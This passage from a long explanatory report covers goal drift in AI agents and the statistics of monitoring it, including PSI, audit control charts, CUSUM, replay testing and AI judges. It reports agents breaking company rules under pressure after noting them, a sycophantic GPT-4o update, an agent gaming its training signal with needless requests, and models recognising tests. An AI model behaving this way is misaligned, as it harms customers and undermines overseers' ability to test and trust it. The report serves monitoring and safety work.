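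The violations came from summaries that left the rule out. Of 81 summaries that AI judges checked, 18 kept the rule, and no agent that worked from one of those broke it. Agents that worked from the other 63 broke it 40% of the time. Summarizing affected company rules, such as a $100 spending limit, far more than general safety norms, such as not disclosing a customer's social security number, which models tend to follow without a reminder. Rules in the protected system prompt survived, while the same rules stored as memory entries did not reliably do so. Chen set a tight word limit for the summaries, and longer ones lost fewer rules, so the 30% isn't a rate to expect in every product.

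### Is the deployment or the model to blame?

Sometimes nobody gives the agent the rule in the first place. Voroshilov (2026), in *Intent Drift at SME Scale*, argues that this is the main danger for small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs), and that deployment practice, not model capability, determines whether an agent complies. The study simulates one such firm, a Hong Kong asset manager with 38 staff and 415 invented contact records.

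The agent's task was to email quarterly results to clients. Only 14 contacts were eligible, because recipients had to be existing clients, be professional investors and have consented to marketing. One version of the prompt stated these three limits, while the other said only that the agent "helps the team with client communications and quarterly reporting". A simulated manager then complained repeatedly that the agent had reached too few people, but never gave it permission to break a rule.

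| Limits in the prompt | Manager's complaints | Runs in which the agent emailed ineligible people |
|---|---|---|
| Stated | 3 | 2 of 15 |
| Stated | 6 | 4 of 15 |
| Not stated | 6 | 13 of 15 |

The abstract compares 2 runs with 13, but the 2 comes from the test with only three complaints. The fair comparison is 4 with 13. That difference is still large, and a gap at least as wide would appear in only about one in 400 such experiments if the prompt had no effect. The abstract also states that 94% of the 220 recipients in the worst run had no demonstrable marketing consent, but the results section counts 131 such people, or 60%. The 94% could be the share who were ineligible for any reason.

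For this model and task, stating the limits helped a great deal but didn't remove the effect of the pressure. In all 15 runs with six complaints and stated limits, the agent searched for people outside those limits, though it usually didn't write to them. It is debatable whether the version without stated limits shows goal drift, because an agent can't drift from limits it was never told about. Its failure is better described as a missing objective.

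The claim about capability has much weaker support. Every run in the table used the same model, deepseek-chat, so the experiment can't show how much the choice of model matters. Voroshilov repeated only the failing version on a second model, GPT-4o, in two runs that both hit a step limit before finishing. Voroshilov was also the only scorer and discloses a commercial interest in advising firms on AI governance.

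Two larger experiments did vary the model. *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 open models the same office tasks, each of which the agent could complete only by breaking a rule in an internal document. Six models broke the rule in 50% to 66% of tasks, and the other six in 0.5% to 6.2%. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) put 12 models under pressure to meet performance targets in the same 40 scenarios. The misconduct rate ranged from 0% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 62.8% for Grok 4.20. These results show that models behave very differently in the same deployment, but they don't predict how often a working business would see violations, because both benchmarks deliberately force a conflict.

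How a model is deployed also affects how often it breaks rules, though the size of the effect depends on the model. When Lee and colleagues moved the rule from the document into the user's instruction, Gemma 4 31B's violations fell from 66.0% to 1.5%. For the six models that rarely broke rules, the move changed the rate by at most about five percentage points. Telling agents to keep going until the job was done, and sending them back when they stopped, raised the average violation rate for rules in documents from 32.2% to 43.6%. Writing the rule down somewhere in the company's files is therefore not enough. In 87 of a sample of 98 of these violations, the agent had noted the rule in its reasoning before breaking it.

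Voroshilov's warning that firms shouldn't rely on buying a better model is better supported. Li and colleagues compared current models with their predecessors and found that misconduct had risen in four product families and fallen in five. A more capable model isn't necessarily more obedient, but a company still has good reason to compare models on its own tasks, with its own rules placed where the agent will find them in use.

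### Replacing the model in the middle of a task

A company might switch models during a task to save money or help a struggling agent, or its supplier might switch them without asking. The new model then inherits a context that another model wrote. Menon's results suggest that a model that doesn't drift when it starts a task itself can pick up drift from its predecessor through this context, so a good score on tasks it started is poor evidence of how it will behave when it takes over partway through.

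The best evidence on how to hand over a task measures the quality of the work rather than whether the system keeps its goal. In a study of 58,000 runs, *The Handoff Tax*, Ganz, Nacson and colleagues (2026) switched models partway through programming tasks. When a stronger model took over with the full record of what the weaker one had done, it recovered 47% of the quality gap between the two models for the Claude pair and 36% for the GPT pair. When it received the edited files without the record, it recovered 64% and 84%. Weaker models taking over from stronger ones did better with the record.

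Other studies found that switching models can also help. Khraishi, Zafar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, changed the model for the last reply of a conversation. On a test of following instructions, the effect ranged from a loss of about 8 percentage points to a gain of 13, depending on which model came first. In *TACIT-Switch* (2026), 254 switches to a stronger model led to success on 113 tasks that the cheaper model would have failed, and to failure on only two that it would have completed.

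A summary doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In Chen's experiments, GLM-5.1 broke company rules in 7% of runs when it worked from its own summary and in 53% when it worked from one written by DeepSeek. So if an agent has drifted or a stronger model is taking over, it seems safer to restate the objective and rules in full and pass on the work itself without the old conversation. None of these studies tested whether that prevents inherited goal drift. It also wouldn't deal with the old shares in the portfolio, so someone would need to review the decisions and commitments that the new model inherits.

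Khraishi and colleagues recommend replaying past conversations through a new model before switching, and recording which model wrote each turn. A company that approves its supplier's model changes in advance could do this as part of the approval. Menon's findings are a reason to include conversations in which the old model behaved badly. The retailer could give the refund agent's new model a session full of needless document requests, then a complete claim, and see whether it asks for another document.

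## Which measurements reveal drift, and how soon?

Replaying a session full of needless document requests tests the refund agent's new model once, before the switch. The retailer also needs measurements it can repeat for as long as the agent runs. It can compare incoming claims with earlier ones, check decisions against the right answers, replay fixed test cases on each version, count what the agent does, and record how customers and employees respond. It can also compare the training signal with an independent measure of the intended objective. The quickest measurements mostly show only that something has changed, while showing harm usually requires having a person judge each case or waiting months for an outcome.

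### Changes in the incoming cases

Data drift is the cheapest kind to measure, because the retailer needs only the claims themselves. A common measure, which comes from credit scoring, is the population stability index (PSI). It compares the share of cases in each category now, P<sub>j</sub>, with the share in a reference period, q<sub>j</sub>:

PSI = Σ (P<sub>j</sub> − q<sub>j</sub>) ln(P<sub>j</sub> / q<sub>j</sub>)

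The population stability index (PSI) is zero when the shares match and grows as they diverge. Suppose claims are normally 50% faulty goods, 40% wrong sizes and 10% unwanted gifts, and after Christmas the shares are 40%, 30% and 30%. The three categories contribute 0.022, 0.029 and 0.220, so the PSI is 0.27. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) gives a rule of thumb that a value below 0.1 means no substantial change and one of 0.25 or more means a substantial change. *Metric Hub* (2026), a guide to data quality in medical AI, sets the upper threshold at 0.2. The retailer gets an alarm under both thresholds, even if the agent settles gift claims as accurately as any others.

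PSI can also raise alarms when nothing has changed. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, ran five detectors once a day for 30 simulated days on batches from an unchanging dataset. With the threshold at 0.2, PSI raised an alarm on all 30 days when each batch held 50 cases, on about 12 days with 150 cases, and on fewer than two with 200. It raised none with 300 or more. This is probably because Singh sorted values into ten bins, which puts only about five cases in each bin when a batch holds 50. Chance alone then produces an average PSI of roughly 9/50, or 0.18, and with 14 features to check, at least one will probably cross 0.2.

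The Bonferroni correction, a standard remedy for repeated testing, divides the tolerated false-alarm rate by the number of tests. Singh credits it with substantially reducing false alarms for three other detectors, but the detailed results list the same counts with and without it. The evidence for the simpler lesson about batch size is stronger.

Even a real change in the cases a system handles is weak evidence of harm. *Label-Free Performance Monitoring of Wireless Foundation Models* (2026) describes a test of detectors on a model that processes radio signals. Every detector was set to a 5% false-alarm rate under familiar conditions. The detector that monitored the inputs flagged 43% of periods in one harmless new condition but only 13% in a severely damaging one. A monitor of the model's own estimation error, averaged over five periods, flagged 96% of the damaging periods and 8% of the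 harmless ones.

The PSI can also miss a harmful change. When the retailer extends its returns period, the claims may look the same as they did the day before, so the PSI stays near zero while the agent starts refusing refunds that customers are now owed. In *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026), the share of a classifier's positive predictions that were correct fell from 78% to below 70%, and none of the monitors that worked without ground truth gave a reliable signal. In *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (2025), Nguyen, Shui and colleagues try to separate harmful shifts from harmless ones by checking whether predictive models disagree. They report few false alarms under harmless shifts, in tests that included hospital records.

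### Errors against ground truth

Comparing the system's decisions with the correct answers measures harm directly, but *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025), a literature review, notes that the company must have those answers. The company also has to choose the right kind of error to count.

The US Veterans Health Administration uses an algorithm to predict which patients will die or enter hospital within 90 days. Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, compared its predictions for more than five million veterans a year with what then happened. Between 2016 and 2021, the first and last years of the study, the share of high-risk flags that proved correct fell from 18.3% to 14.3%, and about 18,300 more people were wrongly flagged. Accuracy, the share of all predictions that were correct, was 89.87% in both years,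 because correct flags fell from 1.82% to 1.42% of all predictions while correct decisions not to flag someone rose from 88.05% to 88.45%.

Deaths and hospital stays had become rarer in the study population, so the algorithm had fewer people to identify and more to correctly rule out. A director who saw only the accuracy figure would have concluded that nothing had changed. Because each outcome takes 90 days to observe, no measurement of this kind could have revealed the decline sooner.

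The refund agent's errors don't surface by themselves, so the retailer has to look for them. Suppose that each week trained reviewers work out the right answer for 400 randomly chosen decisions, and count the wrongful refusals, where the agent refused a refund that the customer was owed. Normally 1% of decisions are wrong in this way, so the reviewers expect four a week. The actual count varies by chance, and the Poisson distribution gives a good approximation of how much:

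P(X = x) = e<sup>−λ</sup> λ<sup>x</sup> / x!

Here X is the week's count and λ is the expected count. The retailer sets the alarm at nine or more errors. When λ is 4, a count that high occurs in about 2% of weeks, so the retailer should expect roughly one false alarm a year. If the error rate doubles to 2%, λ becomes 8, and a single week's audit catches the change only 41% of the time. The chance of at least one alarm in four weeks is 1 − 0.59<sup>4</sup>, or about 88%. There is therefore a one-in-eight chance that the change goes undetected for a month, while twice as many customers lose money they are owed.

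The retailer can detect drift sooner by reviewing more decisions. If it reviews 1,600 a week and sets the alarm at 25 errors, the false-alarm rate is still about 2%, but one week's audit catches a doubling of the error rate about 91% of the time. This takes four times as many reviewer hours.

### Control charts and cumulative sums

Plotting each week's count against a fixed limit makes a control chart, which factories have long used to spot faulty production. The limit is usually three standard deviations above the normal level. Ontario Tech University's guide to statistical quality control gives this limit as λ + 3√λ for a count with a normal level of λ, and p + 3√(p(1 − p)/n) for a proportion p in a sample of n. For the weekly audit, the first formula gives 4 + 3 × 2 = 10, so a count of 11 would trigger an alarm. The retailer's stricter limit of nine gives earlier warnings but more false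 alarms.

A control chart treats every week separately, which wastes information. Counts of 7, 8 and 8 in successive weeks are suspicious together, although none of them reaches nine. A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, adds up the excess:

S<sub>t</sub> = max(0, S<sub>t−1</sub> + X<sub>t</sub> − k)

Each week the retailer adds the new count, X<sub>t</sub>, to the running total, S<sub>t</sub>, and subtracts an allowance, k, which it sets between the normal count and the count it wants to detect. The total never falls below zero, so low counts in a good month can't offset high counts in a later one. An alarm sounds when S<sub>t</sub> reaches a threshold, h. With k = 6 and h = 5, and starting from zero, counts of 7, 8 and 8 produce totals of 1, 3 and 5, so the alarm sounds in the third week.

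Statisticians often choose k and h using the average run length, which the statistical software company SAS defines as the number of samples expected before a signal. It should be long while the system is working properly and short once something has gone wrong. The table gives average run lengths for the refund agent's audit, calculated under the same Poisson approximation.

| Alarm rule | Healthy system: weeks until a false alarm | Errors double to 2%: weeks until an alarm | Errors rise to 1.5%: weeks until an alarm |
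|---|---|---|---|
| 9 or more in a week | 47 | 2.5 | 6.5 |
| 10 or more in a week | 123 | 3.5 | 11.9 |
| 11 or more in a week | 352 | 5.4 | 23.5 |
| CUSUM, k = 6, h = 5 | 173 | 3.1 | 9.3 |

Moving the weekly limit from nine to eleven nearly eliminates false alarms but more than doubles the delay. The CUSUM does better than the limit of ten in every column without requiring more reviews. But it still involves a trade-off between false alarms and delay, and it takes more than two months to find small increases in error.

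False alarms matter because people stop responding to them. *From model failure to system harm*, a review of AI safety in healthcare, notes that people accept alerts less often as the alerts repeat. False alarms also become more frequent as charts are added. If the retailer keeps ten independent charts, each with a 2% chance of a false alarm in any week, about one week in five will have at least one.

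The rates themselves are estimates. *Stealthy Sensor Attacks on IoT-Enabled Model Predictive Control of Perishable-Goods Production* reports a CUSUM threshold set so that 1% of 1,000 simulated fault-free runs would raise an alarm. When the researchers checked it on 7,000 runs, the rate was about 1.5%. A retailer that estimates its normal error rate from a few weeks of audits could be off by more.

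### How well detectors work in tests

Automatic detectors apply similar ideas to a continuous stream of errors. In *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?*, Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026) compared ten detectors on 16 streams of real and synthetic data with known change dates. An alarm within a set period after a change counted as a detection, and any other alarm counted as false. A change with no alarm in that period counted as a miss. In a preliminary comparison, they reported the following results for a simple classifier on a stream that changed gradually.

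| Detector | Cases between false alarms | Cases until detection | Changes missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADWIN | 9,728 | 518 | 40% |
| CUSUM | 91,195 | 2,858 | 60% |
| DDM | 238,456 | 2,689 | 70% |

The delays cover only the changes that a detector found. A company that can check 400 decisions a week would need about seven weeks to check 2,858 cases. The results also depend heavily on the system being monitored. When Iovine and colleagues replaced the classifier with another, DDM raised a false alarm every 1,408 cases instead of every 238,456.

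Across the full benchmark, gradual changes were generally harder to detect than abrupt ones, and no detector was best on every measure. ADWIN found the most changes but was prone to false alarms, while DDM raised few false alarms but responded slowly. Iovine and colleagues ran every detector on its default settings, so tuning might improve these results.

Tuning doesn't always help, however. *What Changed?* (2026) tried to tune each detector to raise no false alarms on unchanging data. DDM and a variant of it raised false alarms at every setting tried. A third detector, Page–Hinkley, avoided them only at a threshold where it missed every change in one of the test streams. All the tuned detectors that monitored errors also raised alarms when only the mix of cases had changed, which could lead a company to retrain a system that doesn't need it.

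Evidence from working organisations is much thinner. In one of the closest recent tests, reported in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026) ran two commercial X-ray products on past chest X-rays from two NHS trusts. At one trust they used CUSUM charts to track how often each product reported each kind of finding, adjusting for patients' age and sex. They set each chart to have about a 5% chance of a false alarm and looked for a doubling or halving of the odds that the product would report a finding.

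The charts raised four alarms, three for one product and one for the other, although neither supplier had updated its model during the study. Some of the alarms may be due to chance, because the researchers used many charts and didn't correct for that. Nobody knew whether or when a real change had occurred, so the study can't show how quickly the charts detect one. The second trust's results are missing because the monitoring system kept its raw data for only 30 days, and the researchers tried to extract it too late. A company that wants to investigate a slow change needs to keep its records for longer than the change takes.

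### Replaying the same cases on every version

A company can test a new version before any customer uses it by running it on stored cases with known answers. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends a fixed set of cases that covers the main tasks and past failures. The company would rerun the set whenever the model, the prompts, the search ranking or the underlying documents change. Because the cases stay the same, a change in results can't come from a change in the mix of customers.

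A system can pass the stored cases and still fail on others. *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (Sun, Zeng and Wang, 2026) tested this on two AI analysts, one that decides whether to launch new features in a shopping app and one that judges whether two drug products are equivalent. Claude Sonnet 5.5 proposed an update to the analyst in each of ten rounds, and the researchers ran each experiment 20 times. The analysts were supposed to approve a useless feature or a non-equivalent drug no more than 5% of the time.

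For the shopping app, testing on the fixed cases stopped every update that broke the limit. For the drug analyst, it missed bad versions in 20% of runs, because those versions failed only in situations the fixed cases didn't cover. Checking only for improvement was far worse. When the researchers released every update that made the shopping analyst better at recognising good features, the analyst exceeded the 5% limit in 95% of runs, and in the worst case it launched useless features 81.7% of the time.

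Their own method freezes each proposed version, then generates new test cases and compares the version with a fixed reference analysis on them. In both experiments, every released version stayed within the limit on the kinds of case used for validation. The drug analyst's released versions also stayed within it on at least 666 of 690 other kinds, and the highest error rate was 5.8%. But the method requires someone to simulate realistic cases whose right answers are known, and its mathematical guarantee covers only the kinds of case simulated.

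Replaying live cases through two versions can also save reviewers a lot of work. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (Balachandran, 2026) starts from the fact that two versions can differ in accuracy only on cases where their answers differ. If D is the share of cases with different outcomes and Δ is the change in the error rate, then |Δ| ≤ D. If a new version of the refund agent and the reference version reach different outcomes on one claim in 1,000, the retailer knows, without judging any claims, that the new version's accuracy is at most 0.1 percentage points lower.

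When the versions disagree more often, reviewers need to judge only a sample of the disagreements. In Balachandran's experiments, this took a median of 327 judgements, compared with 2,906 when reviewers sampled from all cases, and 56% of harmless updates needed no judgements. The method suits decisions with a limited set of answers, such as granting or refusing a refund. Its guarantee doesn't cover free conversation. Replay also can't show how a customer would have reacted to a different reply, so it could miss customers giving up when the agent asks for another document.

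### Why small losses need a fixed reference

Comparing each version only with the one before it can miss a large decline that happens in small steps. Suppose the retailer's release gate accepts updates that are up to 0.2 percentage points less accurate than their predecessors. After 50 updates, the agent could be 10 points less accurate without ever failing a test. Cursor's model can change every five hours. At that rate, a system would go through 432 versions in 90 days, about the time between quarterly board meetings.

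Testing each version more carefully against its predecessor doesn't easily solve this, because the retailer would have to check about 34,000 separate decisions from each version to detect a rise in wrongful refusals from 1% to 1.2% with reasonable confidence. After 50 such rises of 0.2 percentage points, the rate would be 11%. An ordinary audit of 400 decisions would then find about 44 wrongful refusals, compared with four for the reference version, so the accumulated loss would be obvious if the retailer still had that version to compare with.

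Drug trial researchers use the term "bio-creep" for the gradual decline that can occur when each new drug is "not much worse" than the last. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) simulated this for medical AI in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*. Each proposed update made one of two measures 2.5 points worse and the other 1.25 points better, and the measure that got worse alternated from one update to the next. A policy that tested each update only against its predecessor, with a tolerance of five points, consistently ended with both measures significantly worse than at the start. Policies that required each update to be acceptable compared with all earlier approved versions kept the decline under control.

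Feng and colleagues also found a problem with comparing every update only with the original version. In a second simulation, the proposed versions improved for 15 rounds and then alternated between getting worse and getting better. By then the original was so easy to beat that the policy approved almost any update, and performance swung widely. A company should therefore replace its reference version after a real improvement, but deliberately and seldom.

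Lonkar (2026), in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, proposes a "bridge test" for this. It compares each new reference with the old one and adds up the losses allowed at each replacement. If the retailer replaces its reference four times in a year and allows a loss of 0.2 points each time, it can lose at most 1 point in total, 0.8 from the replacements and 0.2 from the version in use. The number of ordinary updates in between no longer affects this limit. The limit assumes that each test measures the loss correctly. Lonkar supports the framework with mathematics and a simulation, not with tests on a real agent.

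Frequent updates also raise the chance that at least one bad version will pass its test by luck. If each bad version passes with probability η, the chance that at least one of G bad versions passes is 1 − (1 − η)<sup>G</sup>. With η at 1%, that is about 39% after 50 bad versions and 99% after 432. Sun and colleagues make the test stricter with each update, shrinking the error allowed on update r in proportion to 1/r², so that the total allowed error stays within a fixed limit however many updates follow.

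### What the agent does and how people respond

Counting actions is often the fastest way to notice a change in behaviour, because software can do it for every case and nobody has to judge whether the action was right. Through monitoring, Cursor noticed that Composer was asking too many clarifying questions. The retailer could similarly record how often the refund agent asks for another document, refuses a claim, or passes one to a human.

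Suppose the agent handles 10,000 claims a week and normally asks for another document in 10% of them. The control-chart formula for proportions puts the upper limit at 10.9%, so a rise to 12% would almost certainly show up within a week. If the agent changed every five hours, each version would handle about 300 claims, which is usually enough to reveal a jump from 10% to 20%. The weekly audit takes far longer to reveal a change because people can read only 400 decisions a week.

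A higher rate of requests isn't necessarily a fault, since the agent may be receiving more claims with unreadable receipts. The retailer can reduce this ambiguity by comparing similar claims, much as Luis and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex. The retailer also has to count the right actions. For example, if the agent learns to phrase refusals so discouragingly that customers give up, the number of refusals may not change.

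Employees' overrides show where experienced people disagree with the system, but the override rate can fall for good or bad reasons. Luis and colleagues asked four readers at each of two hospital trusts to accept or reject the AI's findings on 180 X-rays over ten sessions. The odds of accepting rose by about 8% with each session at one trust and stayed level at the other. Without ground truth, the researchers couldn't tell whether readers at the first trust had good reason to rely on the AI more or had begun to accept its findings with less scrutiny. A retailer that sees overrides fall should have someone check a random sample of the accepted decisions.

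Complaints have a similar problem, because the people who complain aren't typical. A participant in Rao and colleagues' workshops expected users to ignore automated surveys or answer them only when unhappy, and other people may not know they can report a problem. Complaints about the refund agent come mainly from customers with the time and confidence to persist. A sudden rise in complaints is worth investigating immediately, but a steady number isn't reassuring if the agent is getting better at making people give up.

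### Which measurements can show goal drift

PSI can't show goal drift, because it describes the customers' claims and not the agent's behaviour. The disagreement rate D shows that the behaviour has changed but not in which direction. Overall accuracy can miss goal drift too, but a separate chart for each kind of error may reveal it. If wrongful refusals rise from 1% of decisions to 2% while other errors fall from 3% to 2%, overall accuracy stays the same, but the chart of wrongful refusals will probably raise an alarm within a month. If reviewers also note whether each customer was quiet or insistent, they can see whether the agent has begun to favour insistent customers.

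The gap between the training signal and an independent measure of the intended objective is even more informative. Lonkar defines it as the improvement measured by the everyday evaluator minus the improvement measured by a trusted reference evaluation. In the earlier example, one needless document request per claim raised the training signal by 2.0 percentage points but caused the share of owed refunds that were paid to fall by 19.2 points, so the gap is 2.0 − (−19.2), or 21.2 points. Lonkar would measure the gap again for every proposed update, since an update can change how well the everyday measure tracks the real objective.

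The retailer's weekly audit covers only decisions, so it leaves out customers who give up before receiving one. Among the customers who do send the extra document, the agent still pays 96% of the refunds owed, so the audit would miss this gap. To measure the intended objective, reviewers have to randomly sample claims as they arrive and follow each one to its end, including those that customers abandon.

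Even a wide gap doesn't prove that the agent now pursues a different objective, because ordinary mistakes can also lower the number of refunds paid. Tests that force the agent to choose between two objectives are more direct. The goal-drift score from the stock-trading simulation works this way, and the retailer could build a simpler version from stored claims. In half of them, the right answer would be one that tends to bring an angry reply. In the other half, a wrong answer would probably draw no complaint. If successive versions choose avoiding a complaint over giving the right answer more often than the reference version does, on the same claims and under the same policy, goal drift is the most likely explanation.

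## Why can the measurements look healthy when the system is not?

In April 2025, when about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, OpenAI released an update to the chatbot's GPT-4o model. The update had done well in the company's tests and pleased the users who tried it first. But the updated model was sycophantic, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. It flattered them, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update four days after releasing it.

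### What OpenAI missed in GPT-4o

OpenAI trains its models with several weighted reward signals at once. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a GPT‑4o update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

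Invented numbers show how a new signal can do this. Suppose the main signal scores an honest reply at 0.8 and a flattering one at 0.6, while users' ratings average 0.6 for the honest reply and 0.9 for the flattering one. If the ratings have weight w and the main signal has weight 1 − w, the honest reply's combined score is 0.8 − 0.2w and the flattering one's is 0.6 + 0.3w. Training favours honesty until w passes 0.4, and flattery after that. OpenAI's accounts don't give the real weights.

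The update then went through the company's usual checks. Results from the offline tests, which use fixed sets of questions, generally looked good. In the A/B test, the small group of users who received the new version seemed to like it. But OpenAI's A/B tests count thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other things, and the update had trained the model to earn better ratings, so the test was partly measuring the training signal again.

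The only warning came from some of OpenAI's expert testers, who said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed that risk for a while, but its release process had no test for it. The company trusted the good figures over the testers' vague unease, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

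The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, early usage and user feedback had made the problem clear, and OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night to limit the damage. On Monday the company started returning everyone to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception and personality as reasons to block a release, even when the only evidence is testers' judgement and the A/B results look good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests, sometimes let volunteers try a model early, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. OpenAI offered no evidence at the time that these measures would have stopped the update.

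### Correct answers that arrive late or never

ChatGPT's users reacted within days, but many decisions take far longer to prove right or wrong. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) gives the example of an A$440,000 Deloitte report whose fabricated research and quotations were discovered only after publication.

A delay matters more when the system keeps changing. Suppose a customer disputes the refund agent's refusal through their card company, and the dispute takes 13 weeks. If the retailer updates the agent every week, the result applies to a version it replaced 12 weeks ago. The retailer may still learn that something was wrong, but not whether the current version has the same fault.

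With other claims, the customer gives up, and neither they nor the retailer ever finds out whether money was owed. The disputes that reach a result come mostly from persistent customers, as complaints do. If the agent has drifted towards paying those customers and refusing quiet ones, an error rate based on disputes could fall as the agent gets worse.

An audit can supply the missing answers by following randomly sampled claims to their end. But reviewers' time is expensive, so companies are tempted to rely on users' reactions or AI judges instead.

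### Harms that users don't report

*Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) examined 100,000 English-language conversations with ChatGPT from 2023 and 2024 and found some kind of failure in 62,557. Users gave a clear sign of trouble in 12% of those and no overt sign in 79%, with the rest mixed. Often the user left. In other cases, the model answered a different question from the one the user meant, or gave a wrong answer confidently and the user accepted it. Clear signs of trouble were most strongly associated with software development, which fits the earlier argument that programmers who use Composer are unusually good at noticing when it fails.

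The 79% probably overstates the problem for a service with longer conversations. In 63% of the sample, the user sent only one message and so had little chance to complain. Among longer conversations, the invisible share was 50%. Claude Opus 4.6, an AI model, labelled the failures. A second model's labels matched 94% of the time, but matching labels can still be wrong. Both researchers work at Bigspin AI.

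Potts and Sudhof also gave 2,000 of the old requests to four newer models. The failure rate fell from 41.7% to under 10%, and most of the remaining failures were still invisible. The finding about invisible failures is weak evidence about today's users, because these were single replies that no user read.

Users may even give good ratings to replies that harm them. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for exchanges that could distort a person's beliefs, value judgements or actions. Even the most common kind of severe case appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. But in a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for such harm got a thumbs-up more often than average. Some users acted on false beliefs that Claude had endorsed, and most of these users kept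 those beliefs, so they had no reason to complain. The study mainly measured the potential for harm within single conversations, and can't show how often people came to harm later.

Potts and Sudhof propose automatically tagging conversations for signs of failure, without waiting for complaints. They show that this can flag many more suspected failures than complaints would, but not that it reduces harm in a working business. The retailer could also phone a random sample of customers who went silent and ask what happened.

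### AI judges that make the same mistakes

A company that can't afford enough human reviewers may ask another language model to judge its system's decisions, or ask several and take a vote. Voting works well when the judges make different mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested how much the mistakes of nine models from seven families differ. The models judged, for instance, whether one sentence follows from another, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people.

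If k judges have an average correlation of φ between their errors, the number of independent votes they are worth is:

n<sub>eff</sub> = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

On the main dataset, the correlation between the judges' errors (φ) was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise this above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. The panel was right 72% of the time, compared with a predicted 94% if the judges' errors had been independent. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong about 9% of the time. The best single judge did about as well as the panel on this dataset and better on the other two.

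The items were often ambiguous and the models are no longer new, so the exact figures won't apply to refund decisions. But the pattern seems to persist. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports that language models and a different kind of AI judge tend to make the same errors, even with each vendor's more expensive version.

Giving the judge better evidence helps more than adding judges. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) compares judges that see the source document behind an answer with judges that don't. On balanced accuracy, where guessing scores 0.5, judges scored at most 0.587 without the document and at least 0.775 with it. In another test, a Gemini judge with the document beat an Opus judge without it, though both did poorly. The refund agent's judge should therefore see the order record and the returns policy as well as the conversation. Otherwise it may accept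 the agent's claim that the returns period was 30 days.

An AI judge can also save only a limited amount of human work. Kohli cites a 2025 proof by Dorner and colleagues that when the judge is no more capable than the system it judges, correcting for its bias can't reduce the number of human judgements needed by more than half. If the retailer needs 400 human judgements to measure an error rate precisely enough, it would still need at least 200 with such a judge.

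### Models that recognise a test

Test cases often look artificial. For example, the refund agent's test customers might all have placed their orders on the same afternoon. If the agent treats such customers differently from real ones, its test results will be misleading, however many cases the retailer runs.

Models are good at telling tests from real use when asked to. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models transcripts of tests and of real conversations. When a random test was compared with a random real conversation, the models rated the test as more test-like 76% to 89% of the time (AUROC 0.76 to 0.89), where guessing would give 50%. In each commercial family, the newest model scored highest. Models also show signs of recognising tests when nobody asks. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites Anthropic's finding that internal activity was consistent with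 recognising a test in about 26% of problems on a standard coding benchmark, but in under 1% of real conversations.

It is less clear how much suspecting a test changes a model's behaviour. *SayDo* (2026), which tests models that control simulated robots, reports that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of episodes where its reasoning mentioned a possible test, and in 39% of the others. But the paper finds no systematic effect on outcomes. In one episode, the model poured after reasoning that refusing might be the correct behaviour in a test, but that this test probably required it to pour.

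Experiments have produced mixed results on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. According to *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026), Anthropic suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's tendency to mention being tested, and in some cases the model then became more likely to misbehave. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites other work in which reasoning models' statements that they were being tested had little effect on their behaviour. It also mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an assessment because the model appeared to recognise the test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) notes that the effect varies between models in both size and direction. A company therefore can't correct its test results by a standard amount, and auditors who look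 for hidden objectives face the same difficulty.

One remedy is to build tests from real conversations. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes how the company takes recent conversations, removes the old model's last reply and has the new model write a new one. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of these simulated conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and almost 100% of traditional tests.

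OpenAI used about 1.3 million conversations to predict how often its models would show 20 kinds of bad behaviour after release, then compared the predictions with what happened. The typical prediction was wrong by a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 in 100,000 might produce an estimate of 15. The worst errors were roughly ten times larger. *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment*, the accompanying paper, also compares the method with two alternatives, hard test prompts and the previous model's rates, for behaviour whose frequency had changed substantially. The comparisons were few but came from real releases, and the method was more accurate in 8 of 11 with one alternative and in all 4 with the other.

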